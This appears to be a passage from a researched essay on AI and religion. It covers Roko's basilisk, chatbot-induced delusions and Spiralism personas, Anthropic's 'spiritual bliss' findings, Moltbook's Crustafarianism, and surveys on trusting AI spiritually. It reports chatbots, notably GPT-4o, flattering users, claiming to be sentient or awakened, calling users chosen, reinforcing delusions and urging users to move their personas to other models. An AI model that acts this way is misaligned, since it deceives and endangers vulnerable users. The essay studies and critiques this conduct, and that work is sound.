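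Yudkowsky has since said that he never thought Roko was right. He was afraid that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers in spreading the idea. The ban lasted until October 2015 and helped make the basilisk famous. It also made things worse for frightened readers, because moderators removed the counterarguments along with the argument. RationalWiki's editors say that worried LessWrong readers began writing to them for help.

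The best numbers come from a 2016 survey of self-selected LessWrong readers. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about whether the basilisk had made them anxious, 142 (8.8%) said it had, and another 189 (11.8%) said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Most of the worry was brief. About 94% of those who answered a further question had never worried about the basilisk or had worried for an hour at most, while 25 people had worried for a week or longer. Seventy-five people, about 5%, called Roko's argument correct, though eight of them also said they did not know what the argument was.

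Hardly any of these people seem to have donated all of their disposable income, as Roko's AI would have required. Among respondents who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation to Yudkowsky's institute was ten dollars. None of the accounts describes anyone praying to the basilisk.

The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger from the same community, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had come to fear eternal torture by a coalition of hostile AIs as punishment for trying to save the world, the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which the AI punishes people for not trying hard enough.

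Being polite to chatbots is a much milder and more common form of insurance, though it is not worship. Future, a publisher, surveyed more than 1,000 people in December 2024 about how they treat AI. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, on Future's site TechRadar, reports that 12% of respondents are polite in case of a robot uprising. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising?* gives a smaller base for that figure. About half of the Americans in the survey used AI, 67% of those were polite to it, and 12% of the polite ones gave the uprising as a reason. That comes to about 4% of the Americans asked, and some of them were surely joking. Politeness takes almost no effort, so even a slight suspicion that p is larger than q would justify it.

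### Whether insurance can become reverence

Pascal knew that people cannot decide to believe something because it would be useful. He advised the unbeliever to act like a believer, by taking holy water and having masses said, and expected belief to follow. People who join a choir for the company do sometimes come to believe. This kind of practice would also be easier with an AI than with Pascal's God because, as Levandowski told Harris, worshippers would be able to talk to it and know that it was listening. If it answered kindly and well, people who had begun out of prudence could come to admire it for good reasons.

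On the opposite view, fear produces only a show of reverence, because worshippers know they are acting out of fear. RationalWiki describes the basilisk's bargain as "calculated expediency" rather than sincere devotion. An experiment with pre-school children gives this view some support. In 1963 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade each child to play with a favourite toy, using either a mild or a severe threat. All the children obeyed. Afterwards, some of those who had heard the mild threat liked the toy less, but none of those who had heard the severe threat did. The usual explanation is that a severe threat is reason enough to obey, so people don't need to persuade themselves that they wanted to. Later research on this kind of self-persuasion has had mixed results, and giving up a toy is very different from worship. But if the finding carries over, a threat of eternal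 torture would be a particularly bad way of producing sincere devotees.

A superintelligence might also be able to tell sincere worship from pretence. Pretending would not protect anyone if the AI wanted sincerity, and would be dangerous if it disliked flattery. A prudent worshipper would therefore have to become sincere and hope that the AI did not mind the original motive. Children might manage this more easily than their parents, because a child who grows up praying to an AI every day may never hear that the family started as a precaution.

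## People who find a god in a chatbot

Ordinary chatbots have inspired more devotion than Roko's basilisk, which frightened some readers but seems to have won no worshippers. Since early 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and researchers have described people who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, that God or the universe spoke through it, or that it had chosen them for a mission. Few of them seem to have been looking for a new religion, though some now call themselves Robotheists.

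### From a large question to a revelation

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a separate disorder, describes most cases as starting with harmless everyday use. The conversations then drift as the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. Someone who has been using a chatbot to write emails might ask why the same number keeps appearing on clocks and receipts, or whether a dead brother can still hear them.

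If someone asks why they keep seeing the same number, a friend might reply that people notice a number more often once they start looking for it. A chatbot inclined to please might instead praise the question and describe several traditions in which repeated numbers carry messages. Every statement in its answer could be true, but the user would now have a theory to explain a coincidence.

The user then escalates, often by treating the reply as further evidence. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives instructions for simulating such a user in chatbot tests. The simulated user wonders whether a cousin's illness is a test, asks whether some people are chosen for a purpose, and responds to an apt reply with "that can't be random". The mistake is natural because the reply isn't random. The chatbot composed it from the user's own words, so it would have fitted just as well if nothing divine were involved.

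A chatbot may tell a user that they are chosen or that it has awakened. *Rolling Stone* published the first widely read account of this in May 2025. A teacher told reporter Miles Klee that ChatGPT had called her partner a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". A mechanic's wife said her husband's chatbot had given him the title "spark bearer" because he had brought it to life. Followers of Robotheism use the same title.

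Researchers have since reproduced this change in how a chatbot describes itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an experiment in which a researcher played a deluded user over 116 turns of conversation. GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025, at first denied having emotions or consciousness. By the end, it called itself "an emergent mind" that had arisen through the dialogue.

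Finally, an online group confirms the revelation. Adele Lopez traced this stage in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. In her description, a typical user "awakens" a chatbot in April 2025 and introduces it on Reddit in May with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the human often receives the title "Flamebearer". Other dyads reply that they recognise the new mind. By July some users post only what their chatbots write.

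If the users are pasting in their chatbots' words, a dozen welcoming replies may come from a few similar models used by people who already believe. A newcomer could easily mistake them for a dozen independent witnesses. Lopez adds that the timing and order of these steps vary a good deal.

### Sycophancy and memory

Sycophancy is a trained tendency to agree with users and please them. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so training rewards both even if no engineer intends it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

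In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI model label them using 28 categories. They checked 560 of the labels by hand, and the model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

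In one study of chatbot conversations, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. One participant talked with a chatbot about the drug DMT and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. The study had no comparison group, and chatbots may well have flattered people who came to no harm just as often.

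The personas Lopez studied are preoccupied with "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, consciousness and growth, and she calls the resulting quasi-religious ideology Spiralism. A few personas oppose Spiralism, and these seem to belong to users who oppose it too. Sycophancy could also explain this pattern.

Memory can make a flattering conversation feel like a relationship. Within a single chat, the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier statements, so once it has written that it is awakening, it is more likely to make similar claims. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also became able to draw on past chats. A persona that had mostly vanished with each new conversation could now return the next morning with the same name and the same account of the user's destiny. A user could easily take this as proof that a real being had been there all along.

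Some users built this kind of memory by hand. One of Moore's participants asked a chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Lopez calls a text that preserves a particular persona a "spore", and one that brings out similar personas in other people's chatbots a "seed". She tried a few seeds, and about half worked.

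But memory cannot be the whole cause. Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, before OpenAI announced the memory feature. She suspects an update from 27 March, but her method can't settle this because she was dating Reddit posts rather than the conversations behind them.

### How many people this happens to

Press accounts show that such cases exist but are a poor guide to how common they are. *Rolling Stone* relied largely on partners and former partners, who had reason to speak up because something had gone wrong. Someone who thanks a chatbot in prayer but otherwise lives as usual is unlikely to make the news.

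*Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer of the American policy research organisation RAND, analyses 43 cases of AI psychosis. Some of the users thought they had reached "the universe or a higher power". The report is mainly about national security, and examines whether an attacker could use AI to cause psychosis deliberately. Summaries of it differ. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* counts 49 cases, about half of them involving people with earlier mental health conditions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that most had such conditions, and that the evidence is too limited to establish scale or causation. By either account, some people with no recorded history of mental illness were affected, though a reporter or relative may not have known of one.

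A larger collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), contains 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 second-hand. Of the 185, 57 (30.8%) involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and 14 (7.6%) involved a messianic or world-saving mission. Belief in AI consciousness appeared in 45.6% of second-hand reports and 16.8% of first-hand ones. Relatives may write only about the worst cases, or users may leave out the belief because they think it is true and don't see it as a symptom. If the second explanation is right, studies that ask people about harm will miss many contented believers.

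The best-known estimate of scale, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder multiplied this by some 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people.

OpenAI warns that better measurement could change the figure a lot, because false alarms matter greatly when a condition is rare. Suppose 0.05% of users really showed such signs, and OpenAI's system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else. It would report 0.07% (0.04% plus 0.03%), and three in seven of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

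Even an exact figure would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, so a service with 800 million users will have many who were already ill. The figure also doesn't measure how many people worship ChatGPT, because it includes people with other delusions, such as that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and leaves out anyone who calmly believes that ChatGPT is divine.

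### Religious talk on Reddit

Lopez began by looking for cases of psychosis but concluded that these were the exception in a much larger group, many of whom seemed to her unharmed. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. These are impressions, because she gives no counts and could see only people who post in public. Reddit users interested in mysticism may also have been more likely to write posts she would recognise.

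Her title comes from her view that the personas often behave like parasites, getting users to spread them while reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks they may have something like interests of their own. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, notes that the comparison has so far been descriptive and asks what it would predict. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered a simpler explanation, that users who believe these personas are conscious and in danger may be spreading them out of misguided altruism. This would make them more like activists than worshippers, which fits the many dyads that campaign for AI rights.

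Cheres, Groza and colleagues studied Reddit more systematically in *Prompts and Prayers* (2026). They use the term "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. They searched six forums, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual involving AI. For each theme they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments on each, and ended up with 2,051 texts.

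They then had a language model, Llama 3, extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text. This produced 7,857 short statements, nearly four per text. A clustering program repeatedly merged the most similar statements until it had 29 groups, and the researchers labelled the main groups with elements of religion, such as prophets, miracles and life after death. They found predictions of apocalypse, hopes of salvation, daily habits resembling prayer, and conflict with established religions. They conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI.

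The method was almost certain to find religious language, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "Church of AI". They also counted toward prayer and ritual some search phrases that were not religious, such as "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice", although someone using a chatbot for help with a mortgage could write either. A model instructed to extract spiritual points will also tend to find some in any text.

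Several of the quoted posts are plainly jokes. One user is polite to AI so that it will spare them in the revolution, and another is "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death". Cheres and colleagues recognise the irony but still argue that such analogies are more than flourishes. Their study is a useful catalogue of the religious language people use about AI, but it does not show how many of them mean it. The researchers did not measure what share of all talk about AI sounds religious, or ask anyone what they believed.

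### What chatbots write to each other

Some of the mysticism comes from the chatbots themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing tests of a new model, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By thirty turns most had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, profuse gratitude and blank messages standing for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analysed, about 96 times in each on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

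Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and reported that nobody had trained the model for it. It also appeared within fifty turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some where the model had been given a harmful task. A sceptical writer for Stuff (2025) observed that developers benefit when people think their models "understand". That is a good reason not to infer that Claude had a spiritual experience, but it doesn't undermine the finding about what the model wrote.

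Bowman and Fish, who both worked on these tests at Anthropic, give the most popular explanation in *Claude Finds God*. They suggest that training makes the model lean slightly toward warmth and curiosity, and that two copies talking to each other keep amplifying this. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about seventeen times as effusive after thirty turns. But simple amplification doesn't explain why the conversations later calm down into near-silence, and Fish says the causes remain uncertain.

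A person talking to a chatbot would normally interrupt this loop by changing the subject or going to bed. A lonely user who answers each mystical reply with another takes the place of the second Claude. Lopez thinks the spiral personas she describes are an example of the same phenomenon, although most of her cases began with GPT-4o, which is made by a different company.

The bliss conversations themselves are less helpful to someone looking for a god. The copies touched on Buddhist themes but almost never mentioned supernatural beings, and neither claimed to be one. When the researchers let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before anything mystical had happened. Bowman also tried to provoke the apocalyptic prophecy he had seen in other AI conversations online, and got almost none.

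Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, seemed to offer a more explicit religion. Ynet's *AI agents given social network to manage* repeated users' claims that the agents had independently created Crustafarianism within hours of the site's launch in January 2026. According to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*, an agent's "shell" is its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. When the window fills up or closes, the agent loses its memories, which the religion treats as death. The remedy is "molting", or discarding stale information and keeping what matters. The religion has five tenets, three rituals and a website that claimed 1,061 adherents, but not really a moral code. An agent called RenBot, its apparent founder, described it as "a practical myth".

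On Moltbook, owners could give an agent a personality before releasing it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and could tell it what to post. Security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Reporters also found that a security flaw let humans post directly as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software wakes an agent on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a human can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, so gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.06. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of independence and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five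 posts, 15.3% looked independent and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The account that announced "The Church of Molt is open" was among those that posted at irregular intervals.

Timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable computer could make a fully independent agent post irregularly. Li's account of the main check on the method is also inconsistent. The site shut down for 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that irregular agents returned first and treats this as confirmation, but elsewhere writes that regular agents returned first, without help. Crustafarian posts fell from 0.51% of the total to 0.18% after the shutdown. Li takes this as a sign that the posts depended on humans, though they would also have declined if the joke had grown stale.

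A human probably started Crustafarianism, and AI models probably wrote most of it. This would be unsurprising, because a model can produce a whole scripture from one line of instruction. If a human did start it, Moltbook is weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiment of what models do when left alone.

### Delusion or religious experience

For cases like those in the *Rolling Stone* article, psychiatrists have a standard definition in the American diagnostic manual, which Moore and colleagues quote. It defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) ranks beliefs that chatbots are conscious by severity. The most severe are bizarre delusions, which combine belief in a chatbot's consciousness with ideas of salvation or AI omniscience. One example is a man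 who killed himself in 2023 after offering to sacrifice himself if a chatbot called Eliza would save humanity from climate change.

This way of sorting relies partly on how implausible a belief is, but many ordinary religious beliefs would seem just as implausible to an outsider. The diagnostic manual avoids this problem by exempting beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of faith. But then the result depends on who else agrees. A woman who believes that her chatbot is divine might no longer count as deluded once she finds a forum of Flamebearers, because she would then belong to a subculture, even though neither her belief nor her evidence had changed.

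Scholars of religion tend to see something more familiar. Singler uses the phrase "religious improvisation", treating the chatbot as new material for an old activity. RAND's commentary makes the related point that many people already seek guidance from nonhuman beings. People have found messages in dreams, drawn lots and the coin tosses of the I Ching, and we don't usually call them ill. These observations describe the general pattern, but they don't justify particular cases in which somebody stopped sleeping or left their family.

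In 1999 the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues gave questionnaires about delusional ideas to members of new religious movements, including Hare Krishna devotees and Druids, and to psychiatric patients with delusions. The two groups reported similar numbers of unusual beliefs and held them with similar conviction, but the religious members were less distressed by their beliefs and less preoccupied with them. How much a belief distresses or preoccupies people may therefore be a better sign of their mental health than what they believe.

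A case from San Francisco shows how mixed the causes of psychosis in chatbot users can be. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT and became psychotic. The chatbot warned her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were appearing in real life. She had been sleeping badly, took prescription stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Most bereaved people who visit mediums with a similar hope are not hospitalized.

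Unlike believers in God, believers in a chatbot can test their belief by opening a new account, telling the chatbot they hold the opposite view, and seeing whether it agrees with that too. If it does, their reaction can help distinguish delusion from religion. Someone who concludes that the chatbot was only mirroring them was mistaken but not deluded. Someone who decides that the god has gone into hiding seems more fixed in the belief, but this doesn't prove delusion, because religious groups have also explained away failed prophecies.

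If the belief disappears along with racing thoughts after a few weeks of sleep and medication, it was probably a symptom, since a religious conviction should persist. It also matters whether the believer belongs to a community whose members can tell them that they are wrong. The Catholic Church investigates reported visions of Mary and endorses few of them, whereas a forum in which everyone's chatbot recognises everyone else's has no such check.

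Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reported that there was too little research to say whether chatbots cause a new kind of delusion or give old tendencies a new form. Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, told the magazine that both could be true. To find out, researchers would need to follow chatbot believers for a year or more, with their chat logs, and compare them with converts to other new religions. There seems to be no such study yet.

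For now, the clinical reading fits the RAND and Moore cases better, because both groups of researchers selected people who had come to harm. The religious reading fits many of Lopez's dyads. But calling a belief religious does not make it true, and a calm, sociable person with a steady job can be wrong about whether a chatbot is conscious.

### What developers changed

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests showed how attached people had become to GPT-4o, though few protesters described it as holy.

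In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be signs of distress. The company also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards in conversations about severe mental health symptoms had dropped by 65%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

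Independent evidence supports at least part of this. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, in the experiment with the 116-turn conversations, tested five models with a fictional user called Lee, who believed that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro all reinforced his delusions. Gemini told him that his family would see his ideas as a breakdown and might try to intervene. GPT-5.2 declined to write a letter presenting the simulation as fact and offered to help him tell his family that he was struggling. Claude Opus 4.5 urged him to call someone.

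The two safer models also became more cautious as the conversation went on, whereas GPT-4o became more credulous. A long memory therefore does not have to strengthen a delusion, because it can also give the model more evidence that something is wrong. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found a similar effect in experiments that scored how much delusional language a user produced. The spiral became much weaker when the chatbot's replies took this score into account.

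The ranking is out of date because all five models are old by late 2026 standards. Lee's delusion is also a poor test of chatbot worship, since he thought the universe was artificial, not that the chatbot was a god. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a more relevant design, in which the user's delusion comes to include the AI itself, and examines whether the model recognises its own part in it.

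These tests show that companies can make chatbots much less likely to confirm a revelation, but not that fewer people are having one. Users whose chatbot stops confirming their revelation can switch to another company's model, and Lopez found that users and their chatbots often moved their personas this way, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion. Her seeds also worked about half the time on GPT-5, so a person who wants an awakened chatbot can probably still get one. The changes are more likely to help people who were never looking for one.

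Luke Nicholls, one of the researchers who tested the models on Lee, told 404 Media that companies have incentives to build chatbots that feel intimate and keep people talking, and that users who like a chatbot more may trust it more when it is wrong. Whether a chatbot encourages people to see it as a god is therefore partly a commercial decision. A ruling AI would have no customers to keep, but it might be able to decide for itself whether to encourage that belief.

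## Surveys and experiments on AI as a religious authority

People who see a chatbot as a god usually attract attention because they post about it or because something goes wrong, so we can learn little about everyone else from their stories. Pollsters and psychologists have questioned larger and more ordinary groups, mostly in the United States. Almost all of their questions are about whether people defer to AI rather than whether they revere it.

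### What the polls asked

Most of the figures in circulation come from four surveys. NPR and Ipsos asked Americans whether they had used AI for spiritual purposes. Barna, a Christian research company, asked how much Americans would trust AI (*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2025) asked what role AI should play in matters of faith. Latzer, Festic and colleagues asked Swiss internet users what they expected AI to become (*The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, 2025).

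| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | AI users among 1,011 US adults, August 2026 | Whether they had sought spiritual guidance from AI | 11% had | Deference at most |
| Barna | Practising Christians among 1,514 US adults, November 2025 | How far they would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% completely or somewhat | Deference |
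| Barna | The same group | Whether AI's spiritual advice is just as trustworthy as a pastor's | 34% agreed, 60% disagreed | Deference |
| Pew Research Center | 2,518 US adults, June 2025 | How big a role AI should play in advising people about their faith in God | 73% none, 8% small, 3% big, 16% not sure | Approval of deference by others |
| Latzer and colleagues | 1,078 Swiss internet users, 2025 | Whether AI will be superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life | 45% agreed, 28% disagreed, 27% didn't know | None, because it is a forecast |

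The NPR figures are the easiest to interpret because they concern things people have done. Of the 61% of adults who had ever used an AI tool, 13% had generated prayers with one and 15% had used one to study Scripture. Another figure, the 11% of AI users who had sought spiritual guidance, represents about 70 people in the sample, or 6% of all adults. NPR points out that this is roughly the number of Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists in the country combined. But someone who once asked a chatbot about a passage of Isaiah counts toward the 6% just as much as someone who consults one every night. Nearly seven in ten AI users said they would never ask AI for spiritual guidance.

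Barna's respondents trusted AI less with spiritual growth (48%) than with their finances (61%), health (56%) or relationships (53%). Among 442 Protestant pastors Barna surveyed separately, only 12% would trust AI with spiritual growth. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and so has an interest in the subject.

Among all adults, 30% agreed that AI's advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 44% of Millennials and 39% of Gen Z. Agreement can reflect a low opinion of pastors as well as trust in AI. Rudy Vazquez, the construction worker who turned to AI after his pastors failed to answer his questions, would have had good reason to agree. Younger adults may trust AI more or clergy less, but the responses don't show which.

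Among the same practising Christians, 83% were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, 72% that it would replace pastors, and 65% that it would begin to act as a replacement for God. Daniel Copeland, who leads Barna's research, called the combination of trust and fear "genuinely confounding". It is less puzzling if people think of themselves when asked about trust and of others when asked about danger. The 65% is the only figure in these surveys that concerns AI taking God's place, and it measures how many people fear this rather than how many have replaced God with AI.

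### Why the figures seem to conflict

The same person could give both the Barna answers, which might suggest that half of devout Americans accept AI as a spiritual guide, and the Pew answers, which might suggest that three quarters of Americans reject it. Suppose a churchgoer asks a chatbot for a Lent reading plan and finds it useful. She could tell Barna that she somewhat trusts AI's advice on growing spiritually, and tell NPR that she has used AI to study Scripture but has never sought spiritual guidance from it. She could also tell Pew that AI should play "no role at all" in advising people about their faith in God, because she thinks that is the church's job.

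Pew's question about what AI "should" do measures what people approve of for society, and many people do things privately that they would not want to become normal. Pew's phrase "faith in God" also sounds more serious than Barna's "growing spiritually", which could include meditating or keeping a diary. Of the ten areas Pew listed, advice about faith had the largest share of people who wanted AI to have no role, ahead of judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) and governing the country (60%). Only 36% wanted AI to have no role in mental health support. Americans therefore object to AI in religion more than in other intimate matters, and Barna's gap between money and spiritual growth is consistent with this.

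The two surveys also offered different answer options. Barna's 48% combines "somewhat" and "completely" answers, so it includes people with only lukewarm trust. Someone with the same view might have told Pew that AI should play a small role, an option only 8% chose.

Another gap is harder to explain by wording. In a later article, Barna reports that about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month, whereas only 11% of AI users told NPR that they had ever asked it for spiritual guidance. NPR asked about Scripture separately, and practising Christians have more questions about the Bible than other people. They also use AI more, with 44% using it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. These differences could account for much of the gap.

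The sampling may explain some of the rest. Barna filled its online sample by quota, and such samples tend to attract some people who rush through and agree with whatever is on the screen, which inflates the figures for unusual behaviour, especially among the young. Practising Christians are also only some of the 1,514 adults surveyed, so the margin of error for them is larger than the plus or minus two points Barna gives for the whole sample. Even so, Barna found that faith ranked near the bottom of the subjects practising Christians ask AI about. They mostly use it to look things up, learn how to do tasks and get advice on decisions.

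In early 2024 the American Bible Society surveyed about 2,500 people, and 68% did not think AI could help their spiritual practices or promote spiritual health, according to Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024). People with weaker ties to a church and the Bible were more hopeful. By November 2025 Barna found the opposite, with practising Christians trusting AI more than non-practising Christians did in nearly every area of life. Churchgoers may have warmed to AI as they got used to it, but the two organisations asked different questions and grouped people differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a change.

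### What the polls leave out

None of the four surveys asked whether people had felt awe toward an AI, prayed to one or thought it wrong to disobey one. Adding such questions would cost little, but the answers would be hard to trust because false positives could outnumber real cases, as with OpenAI's estimate of psychosis. If one American adult in a thousand worshipped an AI and 1% of respondents ticked the box as a joke or by accident, there would be ten false positives for every real worshipper. Interviewers would have to ask everyone who said yes what they do.

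Polls of users also don't measure what chatbots recommend. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, says that in studies from May 2026, AI systems urged people with problems to turn to family, friends or a therapist but did not suggest clergy of any faith. If that is typical, a believer who takes a crisis of faith to a chatbot is less likely to talk to clergy. Chatbots would then gain religious authority and clergy would lose it, even though nobody had decided to revere the chatbots. The researchers want chatbots to recognise when a religious resource is relevant, without preaching or assuming that the user wants one.

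Some people already describe a chatbot as more than a source of information. *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care*, a letter from spiritual care professionals, responds to a study in which an international panel judged AI suitable mainly for administrative and informational tasks and left relationships to human carers. The letter argues that the public is not waiting for the panel's permission. It cites research by Cole-Turner, whose participants shared parts of their spiritual lives with a chatbot and came to experience it as a guide and companion. This is more intimate than deferring to a reference book, but reverence is for something far above oneself, so people could grow very attached to a chatbot in this way without moving any closer to worship.

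### The Swiss survey

News coverage can greatly change a result, as it did with the Swiss figure of 45%. The broadcaster SRF reported that 45% of internet users in Switzerland believe in "a future superintelligence". It gave the figure just after describing people who expect a superintelligence to lead humanity into paradise, and presented it as evidence that such faith exists far from Silicon Valley.

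Latzer and colleagues had asked about something more modest than superintelligence. Their respondents agreed that there will be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life", a description that an AI somewhat better than people at most things would meet. Of those who agreed, 59% expected such AI within five years. Asked what effect it would have on humanity, 60% of the whole sample said negative, 24% neutral and 17% positive. SRF's phrase "believe in" blurs the difference between believing that such AI will exist, which is what respondents agreed to, and putting faith in it.

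Latzer and colleagues count the 45% as a sign of transhumanism, but a person could make the same forecast just from watching AI improve. Their other questions test transhumanist belief better, and far fewer people agreed with those. Only 8%, down from 13% in 2023, thought technologies merging computing with biology could solve almost all of society's problems, and 14% saw a moral duty to use them.

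People who regularly used generative AI were more likely than others to expect an AI superior to humans (55% compared with 38%). They were also more hopeful about it, though only 24% expected it to do good. Using AI may have made them more hopeful, or hopeful people may have started using it sooner.

Latzer's broader theory is that everyday internet use has become an implicit religion, the term Singler applies to Roko's basilisk. He and his colleagues looked for three marks of it: mythological ideas, ritual use and transcendent experiences. To measure mythological ideas, they asked people whether they agreed that suggestions from their favourite services "sometimes seem to be controlled by a higher, inexplicable instance". "Instance" probably translates the German *Instanz*, an authority such as a higher court. In 2025, 23% agreed, down from 30% in 2023.

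The statement sounds like belief in a hidden god, but it can also be a fairly accurate description of a recommendation system. The services in question included TikTok, YouTube and WhatsApp as well as chatbots. A company's algorithm does choose what TikTok shows, and hardly any user could explain how.

The ritual questions have a similar weakness. A quarter of respondents begin and end their days with these services, but people also do this with non-religious habits such as brushing their teeth. The most common "transcendent" experience, reported by 16%, was that trusting the services makes everyday life much easier, which could be true of any useful tool. The most religious item, that the services help people understand their purpose in life, drew the least agreement, at 8%. Even that answer is compatible with using a service to find a good book or a volunteering project.

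### Whether people think of AI as they think of gods

Psychologists have tried to measure associations that people might not report in a poll. *God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) describes two experiments that tested whether people's ideas of AI are closer to their ideas of gods or of living creatures. The experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, when most people knew AI mainly from films and the news.

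In Spatola and Urbanska's first experiment, 76 psychology students at a French university, with an average age of 19, rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions were adapted from a questionnaire about attitudes toward God. Six were positive, such as whether the student could trust the being to protect and take care of them, and four were negative, such as whether they could see it as bad.

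The researchers then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every item separate and repeatedly joins the most similar ones. AI and robots joined first, and gods joined them next. Humans were in a different cluster, along with the negative attitudes toward animals.

In the correlations that Spatola and Urbanska report, students who gave gods high marks on a question also tended to give AI and robots high marks. This compares students with one another, so it doesn't show that the average student rated an AI as highly as a god. Negative attitudes toward AI and robots, such as anger and disappointment, shared about 43% of their variation with negative attitudes toward gods, while positive attitudes shared only about 7%. Reverence would require positive attitudes, so the experiment supports the idea that people could resent an AI as they resent God more than the idea that they would love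 it as they love God.

The second experiment measured how quickly the 49 French volunteers recognised words. They saw strings of letters and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. Half the strings were invented, and the rest were either religious words such as "sanctuary" or neutral words such as "silhouette". Before each string, a phrase naming gods, artificial beings, natural beings or something irrelevant flashed on the screen for a quarter of a second, between two rows of hash signs. People recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor".

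After the phrase for gods, participants recognised religious words 59 milliseconds faster on average than neutral words (603 milliseconds against 662). The advantage was the same after the phrase for artificial beings (593 against 652), but only 8 milliseconds after the phrase for natural beings and 2 milliseconds after the irrelevant phrase. Spatola and Urbanska conclude that AI and gods share a place in people's network of meanings.

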